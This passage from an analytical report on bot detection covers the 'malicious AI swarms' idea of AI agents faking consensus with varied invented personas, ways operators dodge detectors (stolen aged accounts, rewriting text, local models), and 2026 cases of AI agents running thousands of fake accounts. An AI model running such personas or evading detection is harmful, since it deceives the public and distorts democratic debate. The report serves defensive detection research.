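| Bots' text features shifted towards human values | 0.466 | Unchanged |

In the last test, the text classifier did worse than guessing. Account history was bound to stay as useful as before, because the experiment altered only text. The result shows how well a detector could still perform if text became useless, but not how well account history would work against an operator who targeted it.

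The high score for account history may also result from how the accounts were gathered. In this collection, 46% of the humans were verified, compared with 1% of the bots, and the bots' accounts were on average 2.7 years younger. Collection methods caused such gaps in several older bot datasets.

Some facts are harder to fake than others. An operator can replace every sentence in an afternoon but can't change the sign-up date a platform has recorded. Operators can get around this by waiting, as the Doppelgänger operators did when they kept cloned websites in reserve for 17 months, or by using stolen accounts with real histories. A joint system should still give sign-up dates and similar records more weight than style or raw engagement, and the platform should check whether a verdict changes when it ignores engagement.

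### Malicious AI swarms

In January 2026, 22 researchers described a type of operation that would avoid many of the usual signals. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep persistent identities and memories
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content
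- adapt in real time to engagement and to people's responses
- need little human oversight
- can work across several platforms.

Older botnets repeat the same messages on a schedule, so researchers can find them by building coordination networks. A swarm's personas could write differently and post at different hours while still promoting the same idea for months.

They need not push false claims. Suppose 100 residents are discussing a new road online, with 60 against it and 40 in favour. Fifty invented residents join, each with a different and reasonable argument for the road, and the count becomes 90 to 60 in favour. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the arguments, but readers would be misled about how many people hold them. Schroeder and colleagues call this false appearance of agreement "synthetic consensus". They argue that people adjust their opinions to those of their peers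 more than to evidence, and that a crowd's judgement is valuable only if its members judge independently.

In Malkamäki and colleagues' framework, such a swarm has the same profile as the botnet of sockpuppets. A joint system that predicts campaigns could still find it.

Schroeder and colleagues propose several defences and raise doubts about most of them:

| Proposal | Their doubts |
|---|---|
| Constant monitoring for unusual coordination, with public audits | Operators can imitate real grassroots movements, and governments could enforce the rules selectively |
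| Optional "AI shields" that label suspected posts or let users hide them | Swarms could file false reports against their opponents |
| Stronger proof that a person runs an account, while still allowing anonymous posts | Millions of people lack identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and thieves can hijack verified accounts |
| Openly labelled replies from defensive AI agents | A government could use them to suppress dissent, and too many would drown out human voices |

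They also want an independent network of observers to publish verified reports of incidents, and platforms to stop paying for engagement that swarms produce. The second proposal addresses a conflict of interest, since platforms' revenue depends on activity figures that fake accounts can inflate.

Monitoring coordination rather than truth appeals to them partly because nobody has to decide what is true. This makes sense for swarms that post opinions, but it depends more on telling a swarm from a real movement, which they admit is difficult. Mistaking a movement for a swarm would silence people for organising.

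The article mixes documented trends with forecasts, and it doesn't measure how a swarm would perform against a working detector. Its example from 2016 is a reason for caution, because 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and that content had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to remove the limits of cost and speed that held back such human-run operations. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but considers their influence on public opinion an open question.

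### How well detectors recognise accounts run by language models

Ferrara warned in 2023 that detectors relying on language would struggle with bots that use models like ChatGPT. Newer detectors therefore add other evidence. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines an account's profile, behaviour and tweets. It writes the account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply, and measures how far a standard program can compress it. A string such as RRPRRPRRP compresses well because it repeats, which suggests automation. The system also uses scores from two detectors of AI-generated text as clues rather than proof, since modern models can fool them.

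TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.46% of accounts in the Fox8-23 dataset and 97.50% in BotSim-24, but both figures need careful interpretation. The bots in Fox8-23 are real, but the human accounts come from four older collections, so TRACE-Bot may have partly learned to recognise which collection an account came from, the problem that Hays and colleagues identified. BotSim-24 is a simulation, so its bots behave as its designers expected.

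Even if the lower figure held for both bots and humans, only 28% of flagged accounts would be bots on a platform where language models ran 1% of accounts.

Evidence from phishing is less encouraging. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* cites Phish-Master, a 2025 system whose AI-written messages got past corporate filters 99% of the time in a controlled experiment. Email filters, though, can't examine years of posts and connections as a social media platform can. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that detectors often fail as bot personas change.

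### AI agents running fake accounts in 2026

In September 2026, The New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents to run fake accounts. According to a summary of the story, *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), hundreds of agents opened accounts, posted and coordinated their activity on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. US officials and security researchers considered the Iranian and Chinese efforts state-backed. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and had nearly 80,000 followers. Less is known about the Chinese campaign, which officials described as an experiment.

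The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the models were freely available Chinese ones, which operators can run on their own computers. OpenAI could trace the October 2026 campaigns through the operators' ChatGPT accounts, but the developer of a downloaded model has no such records, so the platforms have to find the fake accounts themselves.

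It is less certain how independently the agents worked. About three weeks before the Times story, Meta announced that it had removed an Iranian network that sounds like the same one. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts with thousands of followers. JNS's *Meta removes 35 accounts of Iranian-linked network targeting US users* quotes Meta's description of the content, "some of which was AI-generated". If this was the same operation, people may have done more of the work than the word "agents" suggests, or most of the automated accounts may have been on other platforms.

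One of the Israeli campaigns was close to a field test. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to control thousands of accounts that responded to posts about Israel's coming elections. Its co-founder called this a safety experiment and acknowledged that the company should have told the platforms. Meta detected and removed most of the accounts linked to the operation. That is encouraging, but to score Meta's detection we would also need to know how long the accounts lasted and how many real users Meta removed by mistake.

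Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes AI as "both accelerant and countermeasure" and predicts that defenders who share what they find will have a lasting advantage. A campaign that spans four platforms supports the case for sharing, because each company sees only part of it.

### A routine for testing and retraining

There seem to be no published measurements of how fast joint systems decline, so the following routine is a proposal and its numbers are only examples.

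The builder holds out the newest campaign by removing all its accounts, posts and websites from the training data, trains the detector on what was known before the campaign began, and tests it on the campaign. One campaign is only one trial, so the builder should repeat this for several earlier ones, each time training only on older data. The test also needs innocent accounts that are hard to tell from fake ones. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends real users who post as often as bots but don't coordinate. It also suggests training a detector on X and testing it on another platform, such as Mastodon.

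To simulate operators who change their behaviour, the tester gives the fake accounts values typical of authentic ones, first for one signal at a time and then for pairs of signals. After each change, the tester records the verdicts on both the post and the account, for true posts as well as false ones. If changing engagement alone moves both verdicts sharply, the system depends too much on engagement.

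Simulated agents can provide a harder test. Ferrara proposed them in 2023, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest releasing them in an artificial network that copies a platform's connections, posting rhythms and recommendations. But simulated agents may not reproduce tactics that real operators invent, so results from simulations should be kept separate from results on real campaigns.

**Track the decline by month.** The builder freezes a copy of the model and tests it each month on newly labelled posts and accounts, with cut-offs that keep the share of wrongly flagged true posts constant. The two separate classifiers get the same treatment. Recall for false posts might look like this:

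| Months since training | Joint system | Separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 78% |
| 1 | 80% | 77% |
| 2 | 77% | 76% |
| 3 | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 68% | 74% |

Both systems average 76% over the five months. The joint system is better for a platform that retrains every three months and worse for one that retrains once a year. An ordinary test at month 0 would have shown only the four-point lead. The builder should keep a similar table for accounts, because the two verdicts may become less reliable at different speeds.

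The score that triggers retraining should be set in advance, because otherwise a team can keep finding reasons to wait another month. With a rule to retrain when recall falls below 75%, the joint system in the table would need retraining in month 3 and the separate classifiers in month 4.

The retraining threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose true recall stays at 80% and the rule is to retrain when measured recall falls below 70%. With 50 labelled false posts a month, chance alone would trigger retraining in about 3% of months, which adds up to a 31% risk of at least one unnecessary retraining over a year. With 200 posts a month, the yearly risk is below 1%. The risks are higher if many of the posts come from one campaign, since the model will tend to get them all right or all wrong.

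People should review a sudden fall in performance before the model is retrained. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends models that detect when conditions have changed and pass uncertain cases to people, instead of applying a fixed cut-off. Reviewers should also check the new training data, because a model retrained on manipulated engagement may classify similar activity as genuine. The retrained model should then be tested on older campaigns as well as the newest, since operators can return to an old tactic once the detector no longer checks for it.
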